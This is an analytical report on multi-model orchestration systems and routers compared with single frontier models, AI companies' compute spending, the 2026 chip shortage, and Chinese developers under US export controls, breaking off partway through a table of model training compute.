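| Test | Quality, compared with Opus 5 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.1 | 4.9 points higher | 67% lower |
| DeepSWE (changes to large codebases) | 1.5 points lower | 36% lower |
| CheckpointBench (based on real Copilot sessions) | 0.1 points lower | 65% lower |

These figures are for the best configuration GitHub found after repeatedly adjusting the system using the same three tests, so the quality results are probably slightly too high. The savings are large enough that they may well persist in normal use, although GitHub recommends the preview mainly for jobs that a developer can describe in a single prompt. All the models ran at medium reasoning effort, so the tests don't show whether HydraFusion matches Opus 5 at its best.

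### What the builders needed

| System | What the builder trained or tuned | Named team | Main outside models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | Under 20,000 parameters, with 1,500 to 40,000 trial runs | 6 | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Conductor | A 7-billion-parameter model, on two H100s | 6 | The same three |
| Fugu and Fugu-Ultra | A selection head and a planning model | 14 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.8 |
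| ToolOrchestra | An 8-billion-parameter model | 16 | GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, plus open-weight models |
| HydraFusion | Rules for choosing models and patterns | 5, plus others at GitHub and Microsoft | Models from several providers |

The same six people wrote the Trinity and Conductor papers, and five of them went on to build Fugu. Sakana AI's technical report gives no figure for Fugu's training compute, which was presumably much more than the Conductor's because the tasks were longer. Even so, a small team with a few chips can clearly build a working orchestrator, but not a frontier model.

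The builders also needed resources other than chips. GitHub built CheckpointBench from real coding sessions on its own platform, and Sakana AI had feedback from nearly 500 early users. Nvidia's team used GPT-5 to do some of the work and, during training, to judge whether answers were right.

Above all, they needed permission to use other companies' models, and customers pay each time the system calls one. Sakana AI plans to add open models and more of its own to Fugu's pool, and users of the basic version can already exclude particular models. But at launch, all the frontier models it named as workers came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

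## Tests of whether a multi-model system can replace a stronger model

A system that picks among several models' answers can beat the best of them only if the models fail on different tasks and the system can identify a right answer. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 49% of questions (0.7 × 0.7) and both are wrong on 9%. On the other 42%, only one is right, and the system's score depends on which answer it picks.

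| When only one model is right, the system keeps the right answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Always | 91% |
| 80% of the time | 82.6% |
| Half the time, by guessing | 70% |

A system that runs two models and guesses which answer to use does no better than one model alone. If the two models always fail on the same questions, even a perfect selector would not improve accuracy.

Replacing a stronger model this way is hard. To match a single model that scores 85%, the selector would have to choose correctly about 86% of the time, and no selector could match a model that scores 95%. Adding a weaker model to a stronger one can also lower the score. If one scores 80% and the other 60%, only the stronger model is right on 32% of questions and only the weaker one on 12%. If the selector picks the right answer on fewer than 73% of the questions that only one model gets right, the system scores lower than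 the stronger model alone.

### How often models fail together

Real models tend to fail on the same problems. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, from 21 providers. On 330 problems from the MATH benchmark, the best model scored 83.6%. Every model failed the same 17 problems, so no router or vote among these models could score above 94.8%. If their errors had been unrelated, all 67 models would almost never have failed the same problem.

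Builders usually check how strongly errors correlate between pairs of models. Chen proves that these correlations don't determine how often all the models fail together. For example, three models might each be wrong half the time, with any two of them wrong together on a quarter of questions. All three might then fail together on a quarter of questions, or never. A selector that always picked a correct answer when at least one model gave one would score 75% in the first case and 100% in the second.

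Multiple-choice tests make combining models look better than it is. For each of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, at least one of 52 models was right. But when Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, all the models failed the same 10 of 79 questions. With four options and dozens of models, at least one will usually guess right, and a real selector can't tell a lucky guess from knowledge.

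### How much routing could gain

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, measured the most that routing each question to one model could add. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks. The best single model on each benchmark scored 82.4% on average. A perfect router, which knows each model's true chance of success on every question and always picks the model with the highest chance, would have scored 88.8%. No real router knows these chances, so 6.4 points is an upper limit on what choosing one of these models per question could gain.

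With only ten runs, the model that scores best on a question may have done so by luck, so picking the top scorer for each question overstates what a router could do. Correcting for this lowered the perfect router's score on BigCodeBench from 53.6% to 49.1%.

The paper's headline figures need more caution. Fowler and colleagues report that perfect routing cuts errors by 54%, but the average error rate fell from 17.6% to 11.2%, a cut of about 36%. They got the larger figure by averaging the percentage cuts across benchmarks, which gives easy tests as much weight as hard ones, even though the hard ones are more relevant to the frontier. A rise in score from 95.1% to 99.3% on one easy programming test counts as an 86% cut in errors, while a rise from 40.8% to 49.0% on Terminal-Bench counts as only a 14% cut.

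According to the paper's subtitle, benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. That figure assumes that all 21 models answer each question ten times and that an infallible judge picks the best answer. By the paper's figures, this costs about 55 times as much as using the best single model, excluding the cost of the judge.

Real routers recover much less than the limit:

- *Brick* (2026) describes a router that recovered 24% of the gap between the best single model and perfect routing among three models, a gain of about two points.
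- *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compares 14 models on 294 questions. Perfect routing would have solved 31 more than the best model. Simply using the best model for each type of task would have solved 19 of those, though this rule had the advantage of being fitted to the same questions.
- Chen built three routers for 15 models and asked GPT-5-mini to act as a fourth. Perfect routing would have gained 4.4 points. The most successful router recovered about 9% of that, with an error range that included zero. Two did worse than always using the best model, and GPT-5-mini chose the best model every time.

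Chen concludes that when strong models disagree, the wording of the question gives little indication of which one is right. A router can still be useful to a company whose customers need very different kinds of work, because the type of task is easy to recognise. Fowler and colleagues found in simulations that the possible gain from routing grows as topics become more varied. They also calculate that perfect routing could match the best model's score at about 15% of its cost. That fits the results for ToolOrchestra and HydraFusion, which were better at saving money than at raising scores.

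### Diversity or more compute?

A system that reads several answers before choosing has more information than a router, but it uses more inference compute. Meng and Zhang (2026), in *ODSA*, tested a system that uses only copies of one model. One copy directs the others and does not answer the question itself. It can instruct a copy to try a particular approach, or to compare several earlier answers and write a new one. When it proposes a final answer, another copy tries to refute it. If that copy rejects the answer, the system adds the copy's own answer to the others and continues.

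One test compared ODSA with a much simpler method at about the same cost, in which the model answers each question many times, then reads its answers and writes a final one. These are the results on Humanity's Last Exam.

| Model | One call | Many answers, merged once | ODSA | ODSA's cost, compared with one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.7% | 60.7% | 60.7% | about 15 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3% | 52.7% | 50.0% | about 11 times |
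| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.0% | 69.3% | 75.3% | about 22 times |

Across these tests and a programming test, ODSA gained 9.0 points over a single call and the simpler method gained 7.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from producing more answers and merging them. ODSA's elaborate direction added the other 1.6 points, which could easily be due to chance because each test had only 50 problems and each method ran three times. When Meng and Zhang removed parts of ODSA one at a time, most of the differences were also too small to separate from chance.

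Even copies of one model disagree a great deal. A single call to DeepSeek's model scored 62%, but at least one of the answers ODSA collected was right on about 92% of questions. ODSA returned a right answer in about 82% of those cases, so it lost more points by failing to select right answers than by failing to produce them. In the example with two 70% models, a selector that is right in 80% of disagreements returns a right answer in 91% of the cases where one exists. Even that 80% may therefore be optimistic for hard questions, though ODSA had many more answers to choose from.

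The experiment doesn't show what different models would have added. Chen tested this more directly by comparing three answers from one strong model with one answer from each of three models of similar quality. The mixed group scored 2.7 points higher on average, and it scored higher in all 60 of Chen's reshufflings of the data. In mathematics, its 2.0-point lead wasn't statistically significant.

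The models had to be similar in quality. Chen also took every possible group of three from 15 models, however unequal, and had each group vote. On the harder test, the vote scored 10 points lower on average than the group's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Diversity helps somewhat, but it seems to help less than extra compute, which a company can use by running its own model more often.

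### Teams of agents on equal budgets

In vendors' comparisons, the combined system often spends far more than the single model. LiteLLM's *Model Fusion* reports a test in which a combined system solved 14 of 21 command-line tasks and a single model solved nine. But the combined system cost about $92, and Fable 5's $70 share of that was more than the whole single-model run cost. The test doesn't show how many tasks the single model would have solved with the same budget.

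Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to make the budgets equal by letting a single agent take more steps than each member of a team, so that the maximum totals matched. They tested nine models on six sets of tasks, with each model working alone and in four kinds of team. In the first kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the second, they debated, and in the third, an orchestrator gave them instructions. The fourth combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents.

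| Task | Best kind of team, compared with one agent | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

On command-line tasks, agents working separately gained 2%, while a team with an orchestrator lost 19%. These percentages are relative, so the best team on financial tasks, whose success rate went from 34.9% to 63.1%, gained 81%.

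Financial analysis divides well into parts that agents can work on at the same time, but in the Minecraft tasks each step depends on the one before. In one example, a single agent took three steps to look up a recipe, move the materials into place and make the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than one agent on tasks where the single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. This could make multi-model systems less useful over time, because each new frontier model succeeds at more tasks. But people also give better models harder jobs, so there will probably always be tasks below the threshold. The researchers tested no models newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team in the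 software and command-line tests.

The budgets were also less equal than they sound. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that the single agents took 7.2 turns on average, while the teams with an orchestrator took 27.7. Its own method counts every token the agents write, including hidden reasoning and messages between agents, against one strict limit. If the looser budget helped either side, it probably helped the teams, which makes their losses more convincing. But some of their gain in financial analysis may come from doing more work.

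These teams consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment mostly tests whether dividing up the work helps. A team of different models would face the same problems on tasks that don't divide well. It would outperform a single model only if its members caught enough of each other's mistakes to make up for the overhead of coordination.

### One model, two harnesses

The software around a model can greatly change its score, even with the same model and budget. In Meng and Zhang's programming test, a single call to GPT-OSS-120B scored 86.7%. The model scored 73.3% when it repeatedly criticised and revised its own program, and 90.0% when it wrote several programs and merged them, though the two methods cost about the same.

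The term "frontier model" is ambiguous because every score measures a model in a particular harness. If the frontier means the best performance of any system, each model should be compared in its best harness. If it means the best trained weights, the models need to run in the same harness, though that harness may still suit one model better than another.

Differences like this also weaken some of the evidence for combining models. A multi-model system is partly a harness, because it determines what input each model gets, when to check the work and when to stop. If it beats a single model in a basic harness, the better software may be the reason.

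Harnesses take good engineers to build but few chips, which is encouraging for a skilled company that is short of compute.

### What independent users found with Fugu

The first people to try Fugu outside Sakana AI had mixed results, according to The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026). The AI researcher Ethan Mollick called Fugu-Ultra "incredibly slow" after his usual coding tests took 30 minutes. He found the results acceptable but not as good as Fable's. Another user used up a five-hour allowance on a single request for a game. The game was worse than GPT-5.5's and needed seven or eight rounds of fixes before it ran.

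Not everyone found Fugu-Ultra slow or expensive. When one user had Fugu-Ultra and Opus 4.8 build the same simple game, Fugu-Ultra took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, while Opus took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, though he still preferred the game Opus made.

Several developers rated Fugu's code reviews about as highly as those of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. One early user said that it raised more than twenty issues where other tools raised about three, although a longer list isn't necessarily more accurate. Reviewing probably suits a multi-model system because a second model may notice a bug that the first one missed, and a programmer can usually confirm whether the bug is real. A selector would find it harder to judge which of two games is more pleasant to play.

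These anecdotes are weak evidence about Fugu's average quality, because they come from the first days after launch and users may have tried tasks that don't suit the product. Fugu-Ultra's benchmark scores suggest that it matches Fable 5, but the anecdotes still give some reason to doubt that it does so in ordinary work.

### When a supplier disappears

Sakana AI also sells Fugu as protection against losing access to any one model, and such a loss had occurred shortly before the launch. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that the US government, citing national security, had ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut off every customer to ensure compliance.

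Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order, but that the government didn't publish it. According to LBC, Anthropic believed there had been a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially stop the release of new frontier models. Anthropic's other models stayed available. At least some customers regained access to Fable 5, since LiteLLM later used it in a test alongside the newer Opus 5.

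Sakana AI launched Fugu ten days after the order. According to The Indian Express, its chief executive, David Ha, said that Fugu "simply routes around vendor restrictions" because the company can swap the models it uses. This is true in the limited sense that Fugu can send work elsewhere if a supplier has an outage or withdraws a model. But Fugu had never used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so the order didn't test this ability.

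Suppliers can also fail together, just as models can. Every frontier model that Sakana AI named at launch came from an American company, so the US government could restrict all of them at once. If three suppliers each had an independent 10% chance of cutting off a customer in a given year, the chance of losing all three would be 0.1%, but it would be 10% if a single government decision caused all the cut-offs. A mixture of American, Chinese and locally trained models would be safer, but after a cut-off the system's quality would depend on how good the remaining models were.

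Customers would also struggle to judge their exposure, because Sakana AI doesn't reveal which models handle a request. To show that Fugu can replace restricted models, Sakana AI could publish Fugu's scores with every American model removed.

### Have networks of models overtaken the laboratories?

In *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again*, Andrew Trask (2026), founder of the non-profit OpenMined, argues that networks of models already beat every individual frontier system on capability, speed and cost. This is a much bolder claim than Sakana AI's. He proposes combining the second-best model with the best open model, and expects the network to get better and cheaper as more models join and routing improves. He compares the largest AI companies to the makers of mainframe computers, which lost out to networks of smaller machines.

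Much of his case rests on Fusion, the panel product from the model marketplace OpenRouter. These are OpenRouter's scores on a test of in-depth research, as given in Pulse 2.0's *OpenRouter Introduces Fusion To Combine Multiple AI Models*.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, merged by Opus 4.8 | 69.0% |
| Fable 5 | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.0% |
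| Opus 4.8 | 58.8% |

The panel of cheaper models is better evidence for Trask than the top panel. It came within a point of Fable 5 at about half the cost, and two of its three models are Chinese open-weight models that an American order couldn't switch off. But the result comes from a single test by the company that sells the product. The top panel is weaker evidence because it includes Fable 5, the strongest single model in the comparison. Nobody could buy that panel by the time Trask wrote his post, because Anthropic had announced the order two days earlier, on the day OpenRouter published its results.

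The main reply to Trask is that a laboratory can combine models too, and can build its system around a stronger model that it hasn't released. It also pays only what its models cost to run, while a company like Sakana AI pays the retail price. That advantage grows when a system calls several models per question, because the chips to run them are in short supply.

Chen's results suggest that models from different companies are only slightly more diverse than models from the same company. On the harder multiple-choice test, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.40 when they came from the same company and 0.38 when they came from different ones. On an easier mix of tests, the figures were 0.53 and 0.46. These small differences weaken one answer Trask could give, that a laboratory's own models are too alike and a network that draws on several companies will always have more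 diversity.

Some of Trask's evidence also supports the laboratories. He says customers can reach Fable's level by combining Opus with itself, and *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) also reports a significant boost from combining a model with itself. This kind of gain comes from using more compute on each question, which Anthropic can also do with a better model than Opus 4.8.

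*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that within weeks of Trask's post, Anthropic released Opus 5, which was cheaper than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. OpenRouter could add Opus 5 to its panels, so the release doesn't refute Trask. But a network that may always include the newest model from every laboratory will nearly always be able to claim the lead, so we can learn little from that claim about who can build frontier AI. The laboratories would be replaceable only if networks without their latest models kept up from one release to the next. The panel of cheaper models came close to keeping up once, on one test, using models that other companies had paid to train.

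## Spending, shortages and what researchers report

Companies that train large models spend most of their money on compute. Epoch AI broke down the costs of three developers, using press reports for Anthropic and stock-market documents for MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Share of total costs | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
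| Compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including everything else | 15% | 23% |
| Everything else | (included above) | 27% | 15% |
| Total costs | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The press reports understated Anthropic's costs. In October 2026 the company published a prospectus for its stock-market listing. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of more than $8 billion, so costs were at least $12.6 billion. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* puts compute and infrastructure spending for the year at $7.3 billion. Compute was therefore at most 58% of Anthropic's costs, which is still the majority but less than the 70% Epoch AI estimated.

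The prospectus also shows roughly how a frontier developer divides its compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers, at least 66% to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, and the rest to free public access. Anthropic therefore spent more on developing models in six months than the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in all of 2024.

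Anthropic's total costs for the half-year were just under $17 billion. Sales and marketing took $3.2 billion, mostly fees to partners such as the cloud companies that resell Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). That leaves roughly $5 billion for everything else, including researchers' pay.

OpenAI's spending seems to have a similar balance. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts the company's 2025 costs at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. The figures are based on accounts that a journalist obtained.

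### How experiments turn compute into skill

Final training runs took only 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, according to Denain and Wu. They estimated the cost of each run with the formula

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price of a chip for an hour

A chip's peak speed is the most FLOP it can do in a second, and utilization is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. The H800, a version of the H100, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25% utilization, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H800s takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, which costs $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. The same run costs $1.2 million at 35% utilization and $1.50 per chip-hour, and $5.6 million at 15% and $3. Denain and Wu consider all of these values plausible, so the percentages are rough.

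MiniMax's higher share also depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two. That figure is a little too low, because Denain and Wu couldn't remove the Hailuo experiments from the total. But the drop weakens the already thin evidence that followers need fewer experiments than leaders.

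All three companies still spent most of their research compute on something other than the final training run, such as experiments, artificial training data and models they never released. This makes compute hard to separate from the ability to develop models. Researchers find out which methods work in large models by trying them, and some methods that do well in a small test fail in a bigger one. A company with more compute can run more tests, so it will gradually collect better methods and more experienced staff, which will look like talent to an outsider.

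If two equally good teams started work tomorrow and one had ten times the other's budget for experiments, after two years the richer team would probably be more skilled as well as better equipped. This may explain some of the large differences in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found between developers. Compute can't explain all of them, because many of the methods in Barnett's catalogue took few chips to discover, and developers still have to decide which experiments are worth running.

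### Why a large share doesn't make compute the limit

Compute costs the most, but that alone doesn't show that it is the binding constraint. A company that can buy as much of everything as it likes will shift its spending until an extra dollar helps equally wherever it is spent. At that point, neither compute nor staff limits the company more than the other, even if one costs ten times as much.

A shortage can even make the share of spending a misleading guide to what limits a company. Suppose research output is K^0.7 × L^0.3, where K is spending on compute and L is spending on staff. With a budget of $100 million, the best split is $70 million for compute and $30 million for staff. Now suppose the company can find only $35 million worth of compute, so it spends the other $65 million on staff. Compute's share of spending has halved, but compute is now the binding constraint, because another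 $1 million of it would raise output by about 2%, while another $1 million for staff would raise it by less than 0.5%.

That formula sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, which the evidence doesn't establish, but the problem doesn't depend on the exact value. Companies' responses to shortages are more informative. In 2026, companies that couldn't get enough compute turned customers away, abandoned projects and paid well above the usual price.

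### The shortage of 2026

Demand rose quickly because AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use far more tokens than chatbots do. OpenAI's business customers and software developers used 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion by the end of March 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026). Anthropic's equivalent service was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, which means it was down for about 23 hours. The usual cloud standard of 99.99% would allow 13 minutes. The founder of one software company said he preferred Anthropic's model but had switched to OpenAI because of the outages.

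Companies also began to ration their products. Anthropic limited use on weekdays between 8am and 2pm Eastern time, and OpenAI set daily limits for some subscribers, according to Tech Brew (2026). GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to its coding assistant. OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator, partly to free compute for coding and business products. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was shelving projects because it lacked the compute for them.

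Renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the latest generation at the time, cost $4.08 an hour in April, up 48% in two months. The price of a one-year contract for the older H100 rose 60% in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. The H100 increase is especially good evidence of scarcity, because the chip does the same work it did in 2022 and old computer hardware normally gets cheaper.

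Small companies had trouble getting chips even when they had money. Cloud providers started to require multi-year contracts, often with as much as 30% of the cost paid upfront. One company backed by the startup investor Y Combinator needed just 120 GPUs for two months and couldn't find a suitable contract.

Anthropic's shortage resulted partly from its own caution. It books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that overestimating growth by a year could bankrupt the company. When demand exceeded its expectations, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, 2026). Anthropic said that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than its long-term contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). The company blamed its third-quarter operating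 loss of $567 million mainly on this expense, but it also had a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, without which it would have made a profit.

Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to work outside the frontier companies. Frontier companies can therefore get more by outbidding other users, at least once existing contracts end. Higher chip rents suggest that they and others are already bidding.

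### Customers or research?

Most of these signs concern serving customers, not research. Even closing Sora mainly moved compute from one product to others.

Events at Google are more direct evidence that research is short of compute too. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a pioneering AI researcher who had left to start his own company. Less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. People who spoke to the press said that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal process for allocating compute. They also said that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research.

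Disputes like this don't show how much the extra compute would achieve. Researchers don't pay for their team's chips, so nearly all of them will want more. Shazeer's departure would be stronger evidence if it were clear that he left because of compute, but the reports show only that he left after the dispute.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that the two shortages are closely connected. The company treats its chips as one pool for all its work and says it has always had more demand than it could serve. Yet in the first half of 2026, it spent about $2.4 billion on serving paying customers and at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use. Moving a fifth of the $5.9 billion to serving customers would have given them about 50% more compute. Anthropic's managers kept most of that money in training, research and internal use, presumably because they thought research was worth more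 than the lost sales.

Other explanations are possible. A training run ties up many linked chips for weeks, so Anthropic can't easily switch some of them to serving customers when demand rises. Part of the internal use is Claude writing code for Anthropic's engineers, which is closer to hiring more staff than to running more experiments. But if Anthropic had plenty of compute for research, it is hard to see why it would have let its service fail so often.

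### What it takes to make more chips

The shortage starts in chip production. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that fast memory rose from 52% of the cost of AI chips' components in early 2024 to 63% by 2026. The main makers of this memory have sold most of their supply for 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor into one unit, also limited production more than the processors themselves did in 2025.

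Processors may now be a tight limit as well. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI processors, is running its best factories at full capacity, and a new one takes two to three years to build. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* compares the spending plans of about 50 hardware manufacturers with those of five big data-center builders: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The builders have tripled their annual investment since 2024, to more than $750 billion, while the manufacturers have raised theirs by only half. Manufacturers worry that demand will drop and leave them with idle factories.

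Electricity and local politics also slow construction. The head of one cloud company said in the spring that other customers had already claimed the power available through 2026. Opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-center projects in 2025, by one count. But an analyst at SemiAnalysis said there weren't enough chips to fill the data centers already under construction, so chips seem to be the tighter limit for now.

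Epoch AI estimated how long a developer has to wait for more compute at different levels of investment.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Chips of its own | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
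| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year. The estimates date from around mid-2025, and the first row is now too optimistic because of the shortage, which left the startup unable to rent 120 GPUs.

Epoch AI expected these delays to slow the growth of compute. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer waits would push that back to about 2035. Part of Epoch AI's argument was that investors would invest in stages and wait for results before risking more money.

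Spending hasn't slowed down. The forecast assumed that OpenAI's compute would grow 2.2-fold a year, but its spending has been growing threefold and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, without waiting to see how each stage turns out. Some of the extra spending reflects higher prices, so compute has probably grown more slowly than spending. Only about $70 billion of the commitments is due within a year, because much of the capacity doesn't exist yet. Time looks like a more serious obstacle than money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that a lack of money is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth in compute.

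Long waits affect leaders and followers differently. A company moving from $100 million of compute to $1 billion can use existing chips if it can find a seller, while one moving from $30 billion to $300 billion needs factories that don't exist yet. This could give followers a chance to narrow the gap, but the leaders have reserved much of the coming supply, and a follower that raises its money today will be behind them in the queue.

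### What companies pay for people

Companies also compete hard for talent. Google paid $2.7 billion to get Shazeer back, more than seven times what MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on research compute in a year. The leading American companies pay junior staff about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after Epoch AI adjusts for the lower cost of living in China.

A large supply of chips makes a good researcher more valuable, so high pay doesn't necessarily mean that talent limits progress more than compute does. Anthropic's compute bill is close to $40 billion a year at its recent pace. A researcher who made all that compute 1% more productive would be worth about $400 million a year to the company. The same improvement would be worth about $1.4 million to MiniMax, which spent $141 million on research compute. Anthropic could therefore afford to pay far more for the same person, and salaries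 will probably keep rising as companies buy more chips.

That arithmetic explains why companies are willing to pay so much, but not why they have to. If thousands of people could deliver the 1% improvement, competition between them would keep salaries down. So the highest pay is decent evidence that a few people have rare abilities, or at least that companies believe they do. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary technical staff. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, up about 170% in a year. The company was evidently able to hire quickly, although that total includes sales and office staff, and hiring someone from a rival doesn't increase the industry's supply of researchers.

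Jeff Dean, formerly Alphabet's chief scientist, has co-founded a new AI laboratory called Discovery Loop. One of its investors, Radical Ventures, has a team that tracks available GPUs and negotiates for them on behalf of the companies it backs. Dean's reputation may well help him attract staff and money, but the laboratory has to compete for compute with companies that reserved it years in advance.

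### What researchers say they lack

In the 2023 CSET survey, Musser and colleagues asked people in universities and companies how much compute they used, what had made their projects succeed, what they would buy with more funding and what limited their choice of projects. Talent came ahead of compute on the last three questions.

Academics and industry researchers gave surprisingly similar answers. The academics spent less on compute but reported using similar amounts of hardware. The two groups were about equally worried that a lack of compute would keep them from contributing in future. Academics more often said their needs were growing faster than their access, but most academics didn't name compute as a major reason they might leave for a job in industry.

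These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they were always weak evidence about frontier laboratories. The survey counted each researcher equally, while a handful of companies do nearly all the largest training runs. Researchers also tend to choose projects that suit their equipment. Someone with eight GPUs is unlikely to plan a frontier model and then reject the plan for lack of compute, so the survey wouldn't record that limit. Asking what made a project succeed is also a poor way to tell whether capable people are scarce, since practically every project needs them either way.

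The respondents who used the most compute were more likely to want extra. They are also the group in the survey most similar to staff at a frontier laboratory, and their answers fit what Friar, Hassabis and Anthropic have said since.

The later statements come from people with an interest in making them. A finance chief who describes a shortage helps justify an enormous budget, and taekim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI has promoted its lead in compute to investors. Anthropic's statement that it lacks compute deserves somewhat more trust, because it appears in a legal document and the company has paid billions of dollars for expensive short-term capacity. But nobody asked these people to compare more chips with better colleagues, so their statements establish that compute is scarce but not whether it is a tighter limit than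 talent.

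## Chinese developers under chip export controls

Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, where several capable teams want to build frontier models. These teams didn't choose the shortage, so their results should show something about how far skill can make up for missing chips. Their results are better evidence of what happens to a company without enough chips than statements from companies that can buy them.

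The chip export controls on China were far from an ideal experiment, which would take pairs of similar developers, cut one in each pair off from advanced chips on a known date, change nothing else, and test both developers' later models in the same way.

Chinese developers never completely lost access to advanced chips. Until November 2026, the controls covered shipments but not remote use, so a company that couldn't buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could rent time on them in Southeast Asia, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Washington also licensed limited sales of the H200, which is similar to the H100, and smugglers brought in other chips. Mint's *Chinese AI developers say they can’t beat America without better chips* reports that the rentals were generally considered legal but typically left Chinese developers with fewer chips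 and more inconvenience than their American rivals.

Chinese and American developers also differed in money and staff. The bank UBS estimated that China's internet leaders had about $57 billion in capital spending in 2025, roughly a tenth of what their American peers spent. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of that year, according to Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI. Some of the gap would have existed without export controls, but the controls probably widened it, since companies can't spend money on chips they can't buy, and researchers like to work where they can run experiments.

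Chinese developers have also trained on the outputs of American models, so they benefited indirectly from chips they couldn't buy. This makes chips look less important than they are, while the shortage of money and staff has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's measurements of the Chinese lag start in 2023, so they can't show how large the lag was before the controls.

### From R1 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. Its team reportedly had 100 to 150 engineers. In *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, the blogger amistrongeryet described R1 as less capable than o1 but ahead of nearly every other model at many reasoning tasks. R1 was weaker at software engineering and couldn't use tools the way commercial models could. SemiAnalysis claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

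The models that followed scored much higher on Epoch AI's general index, but Epoch estimates that they took little more training compute.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute, FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
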